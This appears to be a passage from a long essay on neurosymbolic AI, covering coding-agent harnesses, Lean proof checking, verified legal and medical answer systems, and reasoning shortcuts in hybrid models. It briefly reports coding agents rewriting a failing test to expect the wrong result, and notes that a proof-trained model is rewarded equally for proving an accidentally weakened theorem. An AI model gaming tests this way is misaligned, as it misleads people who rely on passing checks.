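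It is also a much weaker thesis than the one that made Marcus well known. He and Davis had called for explicit theories of everyday subjects, such as physical processes and personal relations, and for programs that reason with them. The branches of a harness typically handle the running of the agent itself, such as what to do when a command fails or a user presses "cancel". An engineer who believed that networks could learn everything worth knowing would still write these branches. Marcus partly allows for this objection. He describes neurosymbolic AI as only the starting point of a plan he published in 2020, and expects its other three parts, on knowledge, reasoning and models of the world, to follow in time.

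### Whether the harness or the model deserves the credit

Marcus wrote that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The obvious alternative is that the models inside it improved. Testing the two explanations would require running an older and a newer model on the same tasks, each in a bare loop and in the full harness. Marcus would have a strong case if both models did far better in the full harness, but if the newer model did almost as well in the bare loop as in the full harness, the 486 branches would explain little of the improvement. He offers no such comparison, and the length of a file doesn't show how much it contributes.

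The same model can perform very differently in different setups, as the PDF tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 games showed, but neither result isolates the effect of the control code. GPT-6 Astra did better on the games in the setup that preserved its hidden reasoning, so a harness can improve without becoming more symbolic. In the loop-invariant experiments, a stronger model also helped much more than extra symbolic assistance. On present evidence, a coding agent needs a harness, but nobody has shown that the symbolic part accounts for the recent gains.

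Upreti and colleagues argue that a score for the whole task hides which part of an agent failed. They propose disturbing one part at a time. To test planning, for instance, a researcher would insert different kinds of error into a tool's output and check whether the agent changes its approach or just repeats the same call. To test memory, the researcher would plant a fact that contradicts a later input and check whether the agent notices. Two agents that complete the same number of tasks might perform very differently on these tests and later fail at different jobs. Upreti and colleagues leave the benchmark itself to future work. They also observe that current agents usually lack a layer that monitors the whole run and steps in when it is going badly, a role much like the one Minsky wanted his managers to play.

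### What the control code reveals about the model

Control code meets both of Smith's conditions, because people can read it and it helps to produce the behavior. Suppose a harness contains this rule:

```
if the command deletes files and the user has not approved it:
    stop and ask the user
```

Someone who reads the harness's deletion rule can tell that the agent will ask before deleting files, provided the harness recognizes every command that deletes them. The rule applies whatever command the model generates, so for some purposes it matters more than any knowledge stored in the model.

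You can't tell from the rule how well the model understands the user's program. If a shop's software should take 10% off an order but takes off only 1%, a test fails. The model might correct the calculation, or it might rewrite the test to expect 1%, a habit programmers complain about in coding agents. The tests pass either way, and the harness may well follow exactly the same branches. To find out whether the model understood the discount, someone has to read the edit, and even a correct edit is only indirect evidence of what the model knows about discounts.

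The control code may also be hard to read. In a postscript, Marcus called the symbolic part of Claude Code "a mess" and said that software engineering needs major advances too. He reports 486 branch points and twelve levels of nesting. The branch points make 117,855 pairs that might interact, more than twice as many as in Minsky's system of 300 rules. A line at the twelfth level runs only if a dozen conditions come out the right way, and a reader has to keep track of them all. Like Minsky's long formulas, such code can be exact and still hard to read. Engineers can at least break it into smaller parts with sensible names, but they have no comparable way to tidy a network's weights.

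### How Lean checks a proof

A proof checker is a simpler partner for a language model, because its central part is small and does only one job. Fermat's Last Theorem is a convenient example. For any whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. A person or a model first translates this claim into Lean:

```
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : n > 2)
    (ha : a > 0) (hb : b > 0) (hc : c > 0) :
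    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The model then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands that apply known lemmas or start an automatic search. Lean expands these commands into explicit logical steps, and its kernel, a small program, checks every step against the definitions and the rules of logic. Users have to trust the kernel but not the model or the search commands, because the kernel rejects any faulty step caused by a wrong guess from the model or a bug in a search command.

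The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began formalizing the proof of this theorem in 2024, with a grant meant to last several years. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), the text of a lecture from November, reports that Claude had just completed the project in eleven days and produced about 14 million lines of Lean. Lean checks that the theorem follows, so people need to read only its statement, the definitions behind its symbols, and the list of anything the proof assumes.

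Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem ultimately relies on. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a physics paper whose Lean code Claude helped to write, explains the command, which lists only the three standard axioms of Lean's logic for the paper's main results. The command matters because Lean lets users write `sorry` in place of a proof and carry on, which is useful for working out what would follow from an unproven conjecture. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) names a few other ways that unsound content can get into a Lean proof, including a command that relies on compiled code rather than on the kernel, and each is easy to look for.

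Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, used the same feature in theoretical physics, where most results rest on arguments that physicists trust without a rigorous proof. He formalized a well-known result about a simplified model of particle forces by writing down a short list of physical postulates and having Lean check that the result follows from them. The postulates may be false, and Lean cannot test them. But a physicist who doubts the result can now examine a short list instead of a long argument, and Lean can report which of the postulates any later result depends on.

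### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

The kernel's guarantee covers the formal statement, which may differ from the claim that people have in mind. Lean accepts this theorem:

```
theorem has_solution : ∃ x : ℝ, x + 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

In ordinary mathematics, x + 1/x = 0 has no real solution, because multiplying by x gives x² + 1 = 0 and no real number has a negative square. The Lean proof uses x = 0 as a solution, and the kernel accepts it because Lean's mathematical library defines 1/0 as 0. The equation then becomes 0 + 0 = 0.

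This is a deliberate convention. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, so the library's designers had to choose a value for division by zero, and 0 was convenient. It causes no contradiction. The usual law that (a / b) · b = a carries the condition b ≠ 0 in Lean, so nobody can use it to turn 1/0 = 0 into 1 = 0. But a reader who doesn't know the convention will take "1 / x" to imply that x isn't zero. To express the ordinary claim, the author has to add "x ≠ 0" to the statement, and then no proof exists.

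Some translation errors are easy to notice because they make the theorem false. If someone leaves out the condition that a is positive in Fermat's Last Theorem, every attempt to prove it will fail, because 0³ + 5³ = 5³. Errors that make the statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the translator mistakenly adds a condition that n is less than 2, no value of n can also be greater than 2, as the theorem requires, so the statement is vacuously true and a model can prove it in a line or two. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* warns of hypotheses that nothing can satisfy and of theorems that are strictly weaker than the author intended. A model trained to produce proofs that the checker accepts will get the same reward for proving a theorem weakened by accident as for proving the intended one.

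The paper reports a test in which a model settled nine of 100 open conjectures. All nine results have Lean certificates, but Lean's library doesn't yet contain the definitions needed for some subjects. For example, it has no definition of varifolds, which are generalized surfaces, so a Lean file can't state in general terms that a surface is a "stationary integral varifold". Several of the results are counterexamples, and the paper works through some of them by hand so that readers can check them without Lean.

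*OpenFrontiers* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often small mismatches survive review. Its benchmark contains 200 research problems stated in Lean, each examined by two AI reviewers. One compared the formal statement with the original clause by clause. The other tried to prove or refute the statement by exploiting loopholes, which helps catch a stray condition or an unexpected division by zero. The benchmark's designers repaired 22 of the statements. After that, 139 of the 200 passed both reviews cleanly, and 61 still had one or two problems that the reviewers rated as minor. The reviewers found no problem that needed fixing before use. Since they were language models, they might have missed the same subtleties as the models that wrote or repaired the statements. The designers partly corroborated the reviews by showing that 50 of the statements with known solutions could be proved in the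 form given.

### OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists in four dimensions. Physicists have used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. Supplying one is half of a Millennium Prize problem, and the other half, the "mass gap", remains open. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's new manuscripts "raw research data" and says the company has asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" for them.

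Five physicists formed the committee checking the Yang–Mills proof: David Gross (chair), Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had helped write the official description of the prize problem. The proof had a Lean version and an informal one. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, reported that the committee planned to publish the Lean version first and 1,147 pages of other material later.

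Lean had already checked the logic, so the committee concentrated on what Lean can't check. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, a November 3 statement, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. They were also checking that the formal proof matched the informal one. People who hope to learn from the proof will read the informal version, and if the two differ, they will be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

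On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that the comparison had revealed a gap. The formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed is Yang–Mills theory. The proof was valid, but the theorem's conditions could also have fit a different theory. The committee drew up stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The result therefore stands, but confirming it depended on five people who knew what the theorem needed to establish and noticed the gap.

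They also found that the submission didn't properly credit the earlier work by other researchers on which its construction is based. No proof checker tests for this. Lean, for example, records which lemmas a proof uses but not whose ideas they were.

Five leading specialists took about a month to review one theorem. OpenAI had also submitted material connected with a larger claim about the Standard Model of particle physics, and on November 25 the committee released all of it, with each item marked as unassessed. Douglas and colleagues wrote that for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is whether it proves the announced theorem. Announcement and theorem have differed on another famous problem too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the material OpenAI published, including a Lean version, narrowed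 the company's first claim. As models produce more formal proofs, checking their validity will take little effort. Most of the work will be deciding what they prove, which depends on how well people can read formal statements.

### Checking a report against its sources

Mathematicians at least agree on what most of their terms mean, but a business report has no official translation into logic. A program can therefore check one only against other documents and against rules that somebody has written.

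Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built such a program, HAIMEDA, for an expert witness in Germany who assesses damaged medical devices. His reports carry legal weight, and he may not send case files to an outside company, so a small language model runs on a local computer. Before the model writes anything, a symbolic step checks whether the input is sufficient. One of its rules looks like this:

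```
ready = (device type ∧ serial number ∧ category)
        ∨ (category ∧ damage description ∧ party)
```

If the serial number is missing, the information in the second line may still be enough. The program blocks the model only if both lines fail. After the model has written a chapter, HAIMEDA compares it with the source material. It checks dates, numbers and identifiers by exact rules that allow for differences in format, so "2024-11-03" matches "03.11.2024". It checks whole statements mainly by comparing embeddings, and also by measuring how many words they share with the source.

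Sigloch and Benzmüller planted errors in texts and ran each check 100 times:

| What HAIMEDA checked | False content it caught | Missing content it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Required inputs | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | 76% | 90% |
| Statements | 72% | 65% |

The perfect score measures only whether the required information is present, so a serial number with two digits swapped would satisfy the rule above just as well as the right one. The 83% is lower than one might expect from an exact comparison of dates because the comparison depends on HAIMEDA first finding the dates in the text. It does that with hand-written patterns that don't cover every way of writing a value.

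HAIMEDA's check on statements is useful, but at 72% it is well short of a guarantee. If a report contained five false statements and the check caught each one independently with 72% probability, it would catch all five only about 19% of the time (0.72⁵). False statements are hard to catch because a plausible one may be worded much like a true one. For example, "The pump failed after a fall" and "The pump failed before a fall" have nearly the same words and probably similar embeddings.

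The expert also timed himself on three reports with HAIMEDA and three without it. With it, writing took half as long and research took a third less time, but final review took twice as long, for an overall time saving of 30%. Six reports by one person are too few to show how much time others would save. The longer review suggests that the system moved some of his work from writing to checking. Sigloch and Benzmüller didn't measure whether he came to accept the model's text too readily, which is the main risk when a checker catches most errors but not all.

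### Certified answers about contracts

HAIMEDA looks for unsupported text after a model has written it. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe a system, CPUNeSy, that checks for support earlier, before it derives an answer. A language model reads the source and proposes facts and rules, but it doesn't write the final conclusion. A gate checks whether the source supports each proposal, a symbolic program derives the answer from the proposals that pass, and a certificate lists the premises and steps. The gate is also designed to reject any proposed fact that should be derived. For example, if the question is whether a customer may cancel, the gate should reject "the customer may cancel" as a premise. The model reads each question twice, and the system declines to answer if the two readings lead to different results.

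Li and colleagues tested which part of their system helps, using 240 legal questions that require applying two to four rules in a row, some with one link in the chain deliberately broken. The best purely neural method got 87.9% right, and a language model with a symbolic solver but no certificates got 98.8%. The full system got 97.1% because it declined to answer seven questions; it answered the other 233 correctly. The improvement in accuracy therefore came from the solver. Li and colleagues say that certification is meant to withhold doubtful answers, not to get more answers right.

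On these questions, two models did better with the full system than with the stronger neural method, one did equally well, and two did worse by 7.9 percentage points. The two that did worse tended to misread a question in the same way each time.

Real documents are harder. ContractNLI is a public test that asks whether statements follow from a contract, and MedCalc-Bench requires medical calculations from patient notes. Li and colleagues ran both with two language models, Seed and DeepSeek:

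| Test and model | Model without CPUNeSy, better of two methods | Share of questions CPUNeSy answered | Accuracy on those | Accuracy on all questions, counting no answer as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, Seed | 79.6% | 93.0% | 87.6% | 81.4% |
| Contracts, DeepSeek | 79.9% | 79.9% | 88.7% | 70.9% |
| Medical, Seed | 76.2% | 78.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% |
| Medical, DeepSeek | 85.5% | 66.6% | 95.2% | 63.5% |

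Someone who needs an answer to every question would usually do better to ask the model directly. CPUNeSy suits an office that can pass the unanswered questions to a person, or to the same model with a warning that its replies are unchecked. When Li and colleagues sent the unanswered medical questions back to the model, overall accuracy rose to about 90% with both models.

The contract results also show how little the word "certified" can mean to a client. Of the answers that CPUNeSy gave about contracts, 12.4% were wrong with Seed and 11.3% with DeepSeek, so roughly one certified answer in eight or nine was false. A made-up example shows how this can happen with no error of logic:

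```
Contract:         "The customer may cancel within 30 days of delivery."
Model's premise:  the customer may cancel only within 30 days of signing
Facts:            signed March 1, delivered March 20, today April 10
Conclusion:       the customer may no longer cancel
```

The conclusion follows from the premise and the facts, since 30 days from March 1 ended on March 31. But under the contract, the 30 days start at delivery, so the customer has until April 19. The rule against inserting conclusions doesn't prevent this mistake, because a premise may legitimately mention "signing". Only comparing the premise with the contract would reveal it.

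CPUNeSy makes that comparison with a language model, which may misread the clause in the same way as the first reading did. Li and colleagues measured the comparison's effect by keeping the model's readings fixed and switching the comparison on and off. With DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers had passed because both readings agreed. The comparison removed 63 of them, along with 51 right answers. With Seed, it removed 14 right answers and only 8 of 128 wrong ones.

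Asking for more readings wouldn't solve this either. Suppose the system takes k readings and follows the majority. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the probability of giving a wrong answer lies between two limits:

β(1 − e^(−2k(½ − σ)²)) ≤ error ≤ β + e^(−2kδ²)

Here β is the share of questions that the model tends to misread in the same way each time. On those questions, the chance of escaping the shared mistake is at most σ, which is below one half. On the others, the chance of a correct reading is at least ½ + δ. As k grows, both exponential terms shrink toward zero and both limits approach β. Extra readings therefore remove random mistakes but not shared ones. If a model consistently confuses delivery with signing in 10% of contracts, the system will still be wrong about 10% of the time after a thousand readings.

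A certificate is still much easier to inspect than a network. It lists the premises that produced an answer, so a lawyer who reads "within 30 days of signing" beside the original clause can find the mistake in a minute. CPUNeSy is also designed to drop every stored conclusion that depends on a premise when somebody removes it.

But the lawyer has inspected only the system's record of one contract. The model's knowledge of how contracts work, which it used to turn the clause into a premise, is still in its weights, and neither the certificate nor the solver checks it. Likewise, when a model writes a proof for Lean or an edit for Claude Code, the system verifies some of the model's output but doesn't inspect the knowledge behind it. If the lawyer corrects the premise about cancellation, the system will give the right date for this customer, but the model may make the same mistake in the next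 contract.

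## When the symbols in a trained hybrid system stand for the wrong things

A lawyer can catch a misread clause because the contract system states its premises as sentences, which she can compare with the original. In many other hybrid systems, a neural network converts an image into named concepts, such as "red light" or "pedestrian", and fixed rules derive an answer from them. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato and Teso (2023) described a common belief that these concepts are easier for people to understand because they comply with the rules.

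Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes a strong version of this claim. Yang wants systems to expose intermediate "checkpoints" while they compute an answer. People must be able to understand these checkpoints without extra tools, and changing one must change what follows. Yang argues that language models lack such checkpoints, but that the representations in a symbolic system are "human-understandable by construction". In one of Yang's examples, a customer-service agent has a checkpoint at the refund amount, which the company can audit or change.

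These requirements are close to Smith's two conditions. Designers can meet the second by making the answer depend on the concepts. The first is harder to meet because it depends on how a concept gets its meaning. A refund amount of 40 means $40 because the payment software will pay out $40. Nothing similar fixes the meaning of "the returned item is damaged", which a network might infer from a customer's photo. A programmer chose that name before training, and training may attach it to something else.

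### Correct sums from misread digits

The standard research example uses pairs of handwritten digit images. A network processes each image separately and gives a probability for every digit, and a fixed program adds the two digits. The training data include the sum for each pair but not labels for the individual digits, because labeling concepts is expensive.

DeepProbLog, a widely studied hybrid, computes the probability of a sum by adding up the probabilities of all the pairs that produce it. If the digits run from 0 to 4, then:

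P(sum = 5) = P(1, 4) + P(2, 3) + P(3, 2) + P(4, 1)

Training raises this total when the correct sum is 5, and any of the four pairs is enough. A network that reads images of a 2 and a 3 as 4 and 1 gets full credit.

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, trained hybrids on only four sums. Two wrong ways of reading the digits get all four right:

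| Images | Correct sum | First wrong reading | Second wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| 3 and 4 (new) | 7 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 1 + 2 = 3 |

The first two sums force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads the image of a 2 as some digit a, it has to read a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. All three stay between 0 and 4 only if a is 2, 3 or 4, and 2 is correct, so there are exactly two wrong readings. Both fail on ten of the eleven pairs missing from the training data, including the one in the last row, and succeed only on 1 + 1.

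The three hybrids that Marconato and colleagues tested behaved much like this. They got at least 90% of the familiar sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Their accuracy on sums with new combinations of digits was barely above zero. They were also very confident about the digits they misread.

Suppose the images show a 2 and a 4, in that order. A record of the system's steps might contain "4 + 2 = 6". The addition and the answer are both correct, so only someone who also looked at the images would notice that the system had mistaken each digit for the other.

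### Counting the wrong readings

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of this problem. It defines a reasoning shortcut as an assignment of concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. Training for longer on the same examples can't remove a shortcut, because the error on the answers is already as low as it can get.

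Their theory also counts the shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in an example, α a rule for replacing true concepts with the ones the network reports, and β the fixed rules that turn concepts into an answer. Then:

number of shortcuts = (number of α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts one because the correct reading also fits. In the digit example, each of the five digits can be read as any of the five, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 possible replacements. Three of them fit all four sums, so there are two shortcuts. The formula assumes that each image has one correct reading and each combination of concepts has one correct answer. It counts only fixed replacements, but a network can also mix several.

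The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the design of the network. To see how much the design can matter, suppose a system reads images of two binary digits and must answer 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and the training data include all four combinations. A network that reads both images together can map the four combinations to digit pairs in 4⁴ = 256 ways. Of these, 16 always give the right answer, and all but the correct reading are shortcuts, which leaves 15. If the network has to read each image separately, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. No amount of data will remove it, because flipping both digits never changes whether they match.

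*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews two results on when the problem disappears. The first is that if the count is zero, any network that fits the answers perfectly must have learned the right concepts. This holds only if the system is always less confident in its answer when it is uncertain between two readings that lead to different answers. Probabilistic hybrids such as DeepProbLog meet that condition, but some that use fuzzy logic may not.

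The second result applies when the same network reads each of k items separately. It requires that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all give different sums, but the matching task does not. If the condition holds, the error on concepts shrinks at least in proportion to the kth root of the error on answers. For two digits, cutting the error on sums by a factor of 100 therefore guarantees only about a tenfold cut in misread digits.

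Designers can do some of this checking before they train anything. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of tests called rsbench and a program that counts a task's shortcuts. For a rule that three binary digits must all be 1, the program found 6 shortcuts when the training data covered every combination. With a single training example, it found 48 or 336, depending on whether the example satisfied the rule. But the program cannot handle rsbench's one task with real street scenes, which doesn't meet the theory's assumptions. So the guarantees are strongest for artificial tasks, where a wrong concept does little harm.

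### Pedestrians and red lights

The real street scenes come from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images. A system has to identify 21 concepts, such as "green light" and "obstacle", and work out whether the car may go forward, stop, turn left or turn right. One rule is that the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, so a network that confuses the two still gives the right answer.

Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on this task using labels only for the correct actions. They measured performance by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both false alarms and misses. The system scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When they also trained it on concept labels, it scored 68.2 on actions and 60.5 on concepts.

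The gap between 71.4 and 39.4 overstates the effect of shortcuts. Even with labels, the network reached only about 60 on concepts, partly because some labels were poor and presumably also because street scenes are hard to read. The 21-point gain from adding labels is a better estimate of what the system lost by learning from actions alone.

If the car only ever has to follow the same rules on similar roads, confusing pedestrians with red lights does no harm. Marconato and colleagues say that shortcuts don't make such systems unusable where people need only accurate answers that obey the rules. The confusion becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts. For example, engineers might install the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. If the network then mistakes a pedestrian for a red light during an emergency, the ambulance will drive on.

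Bortolotti and colleagues tested this case with computer-generated street scenes. They trained five systems under the ordinary rules, then changed the rules for emergencies:

| System | Actions, F1 | Concepts, F1 | Actions under emergency rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (hybrid) | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (hybrid) | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Network with a layer of named concepts, some labeled | 60 | 61 | 45 |
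| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
| Network using CLIP, a pretrained image model | 90 | 43 | 81 |

The hybrids' concepts scored below 50, but the hybrids handled the new rules much better than the ordinary network, whose score fell by 46 points. Explicit rules therefore seem to help even when many of the concepts are wrong. The system with CLIP had the lowest concept score and did best under the new rules, so a poor concept score doesn't reliably predict failure. However, the last two systems don't output concepts, so Bortolotti and colleagues had to estimate them from the networks' internal activity. That method can add noise, so these two systems' concept scores are only roughly comparable with the others.

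### Pretrained models

CLIP was pretrained on images and captions, but its concepts still scored only 43 after a network on top of it was trained on actions. Another way to use a pretrained model is to prompt it directly for the concepts and pass its output to a program. This involves no training on answers, so nothing rewards the model for naming the wrong thing.

*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with hybrids trained on answers. The trained hybrids were more accurate on three of five tasks, by 11 to 31 percentage points, and the prompted models were more accurate on the other two, by 15 and 39 points. The prompted models included Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now far from the state of the art. The gap generally narrowed or reversed as models got larger.

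Training had its biggest advantage in identifying plants from a photograph of a leaf. The program uses descriptions of the leaf's edge, shape and texture to follow a decision tree to a name. Stein and colleagues took cases where a trained hybrid called Scallop named the plant correctly and Gemini did not, and asked people to judge Scallop's descriptions. People judged the edge description wrong 58.8% of the time and the shape description wrong 60% of the time. They disagreed too much about texture for those answers to be informative. In one photograph, Scallop reported a finely toothed edge that is hard to make out, and this led to the right plant.

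On the three tasks where Stein and colleagues could check the concepts, they looked at cases that Scallop, the trained hybrid, got right and the prompted model got wrong. Scallop had the right concepts in 0%, 14% and 16% of these cases. Because the cases were selected, the figures don't describe Scallop's concepts in general, but they suggest that most of its lead on the leaf task came from reporting whatever led to the right name. Part of the problem is the decision tree, which depends on details that a photograph may not show. An accurate description of the leaf then leads to the wrong plant, and training on answers teaches the network to give a false description.

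A prompted model uses words in their ordinary meanings because it learned them from a wide variety of text and images, rather than from one set of rules. It can still misread an image, and in one example Gemini got the size of a cube wrong. But such an error is easier to find than a shortcut because it tends to make the final answer wrong.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts as well as the answers. In the worst case, designers have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can learn the labeled combinations and misread the rest. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are about two million combinations, although traffic rules exclude some. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labeling needed by using a few labeled examples of each concept as prototypes and training the network to classify new images by their similarity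 to them. The paper reports large improvements on digits, shapes and BDD-OIA. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster in the network's embeddings. The overview by Marconato and colleagues lists the method as preventing all shortcuts on the artificial tasks but not on BDD-OIA.

Training on several tasks at once can remove shortcuts without any labeled concepts. If the system in the digit example must also predict products, both wrong readings fail. The product of the images 2 and 4 is 8, but the first wrong reading gives 3 × 3 = 9. The product of 2 and 3 is 6, but the second gives 4 × 1 = 4. In a similar experiment by Marconato and colleagues, three hybrids scored about 0 on concepts when trained only on sums, 38 to 78 when trained only on products, and at least 98 when trained on both. The second task has to be well chosen. If the system is trained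 on the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 and must also predict whether the first digit is larger, it can still get every answer right by reading the images as 3 + 6 and 4 + 1. Outside arithmetic, a suitable second task may not exist.

Another remedy is to train the network to reconstruct each image from the concepts it outputs and style details such as handwriting. This penalizes a network that gives different digits the same name. It would catch both wrong readings in the table above, since the first calls both 2 and 4 a "3" and the second calls both 1 and 3 a "1". But it can't detect a shortcut that only swaps names, because each name still corresponds to one kind of image. On a harder digit task, reconstruction alone left the concept scores at 0.1 or lower. Adding some labeled digits and a penalty for using too few digits raised the scores to 96 and 98 in two hybrids, but only to 47 in the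 third. Street scenes are also much harder to reconstruct than digits.

The BEARS method leaves the shortcuts in place and is meant to reveal them. It trains several networks to give the right answers while differing as much as possible in the concepts they predict, then averages those predictions. In the digit example, three networks with the three possible readings would give the same label to the image of a 0 but label the image of a 3 as "3", "2" and "1". A user would then know to trust the 0 and doubt the 3. On that task, BEARS cut the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts and its accuracy from 69 to 37 percentage points. On BDD-OIA, the gap fell from 84 to 58 points, which still leaves the system badly overconfident.

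BEARS requires training five to ten networks instead of one, but it can reduce the number of labels needed. On a puzzle about shapes and colors, Marconato and colleagues requested labels for the objects on which the networks disagreed most. After 50 requests, the system identified more than 90% of concepts correctly, compared with about 75% when objects were chosen at random. Disagreement is stronger evidence that a concept is unreliable than agreement is that it is correct, because all the networks may have found the same shortcut.

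Researchers are still working on cheaper remedies. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints together in a single matrix and find that how designers connect the rules to the network is critical. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still describe finding an effective remedy without substantial labeling costs as an open problem.

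### Checking what a concept means

A shortcut meets half of Yang's definition. Changing "red light" to "no red light" at the checkpoint may change the car's decision, as the definition requires. The concept also has a readable name, but in this system the name may mean "red light or pedestrian". An inspector can find this out only by comparing the network's concept outputs with images whose contents are known, which is the kind of outside check Yang hoped to make unnecessary.

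Formal verification has the same weakness. Engineers may want to prove that a car always stops for pedestrians, and some verification tools use a trained network to define "pedestrian". If that network responds to something else, the proof may be valid without showing that the car stops for people. A Lean theorem can also fail to express the intended claim, but people can fix that by reading the definitions more carefully, which doesn't work when the definition is a set of weights.

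Renaming the concepts after training helps only if the network gives different concepts different labels. If it labels every 0 as "1" and every 1 as "0", swapping the names fixes the error. But if it labels both 2 and 4 as "3", renaming can't separate them.

Testing a concept takes far fewer labels than training on it. If a network finds the pedestrian in all of 100 randomly chosen images, it probably misses fewer than about 3% of pedestrians in similar images. But the inspector also needs images in which concepts that the rules treat alike appear separately, such as a pedestrian at a green light or a red light on an empty street. If every pedestrian in the test stands at a red light, a network that detects only red lights will get a perfect score for pedestrians.

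## What experiments inside neural networks find

The designers of the hybrids that misread digits and street scenes had at least named the concepts before training. A language model has no such names, only its weights and the numbers it computes with them. Minsky wrote that knowledge in this form is inaccessible from outside the network. Anyone can now download the weights of a large open model and record every number it produces, so the knowledge is accessible in a literal sense. The harder question is whether people can find parts among those numbers that mean something and affect what the model does.

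Claims about what a neural network contains vary in strength. To show that a network contains a certain structure, researchers need a description that fits its numbers. To show that the structure causes behavior, they also have to change it and see the behavior change as they predicted. To claim a complete list of what the network knows, they would have to show that they had missed nothing. Experiments now support many claims about structure and some about causes, but nobody has come close to a complete list for a large network.

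### How a network can distinguish "ab" from "ba"

The simplest way for a network to represent several letters or words at once is to add their embeddings, but a sum doesn't record their order. If a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), then "ab" and "ba" both become (4, 3).

The scheme with which Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn, multiplying each item by its role and adding the resulting grids, does keep the order. He gave it a general form in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). For two letters, the roles can be "first" and "second". With first = (1, 1) and second = (1, −1):

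```
"ab" = a ⊗ first  +  b ⊗ second

     = [ 1  1 ]   +  [ 3  -3 ]   =   [ 4  -2 ]
       [ 2  2 ]      [ 1  -1 ]       [ 3   1 ]

"ba" = b ⊗ first  +  a ⊗ second

     = [ 3  3 ]   +  [ 1  -1 ]   =   [ 4   2 ]
       [ 1  1 ]      [ 2  -2 ]       [ 3  -1 ]
```

The left column is the plain sum (4, 3) in both cases. The right column holds a − b for "ab" and b − a for "ba", so it records the order.

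To read a letter back, multiply each row of the grid by the numbers for its role, add the products, and divide by 2:

```
first letter of "ab":    (4 - 2, 3 + 1) / 2  =  (1, 2)  =  a
second letter of "ab":   (4 + 2, 3 - 1) / 2  =  (3, 1)  =  b
```

The same steps applied to "ba" give b first and then a. The other letter cancels out because the two roles are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × −1 = 0). We divide by 2 because each role multiplied by itself gives 2. Recovery can also be exact when the roles aren't at right angles, as long as no role is a combination of the others, and it often works well even when that condition fails.

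A trained network is unlikely to contain such a tidy grid. A more realistic version stretches and mixes the numbers:

E = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + c

Here f₁ and f₂ are the items, r₁ and r₂ are their roles, W is a fixed table of multipliers and c is a fixed list of numbers. After the mixing, every number in E may depend on every letter and every position. A person looking at E would see no pattern, but E still has an exact structure, and a later layer of the network can undo the mixing with multiplication and addition.

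### An equation in place of the network's own numbers

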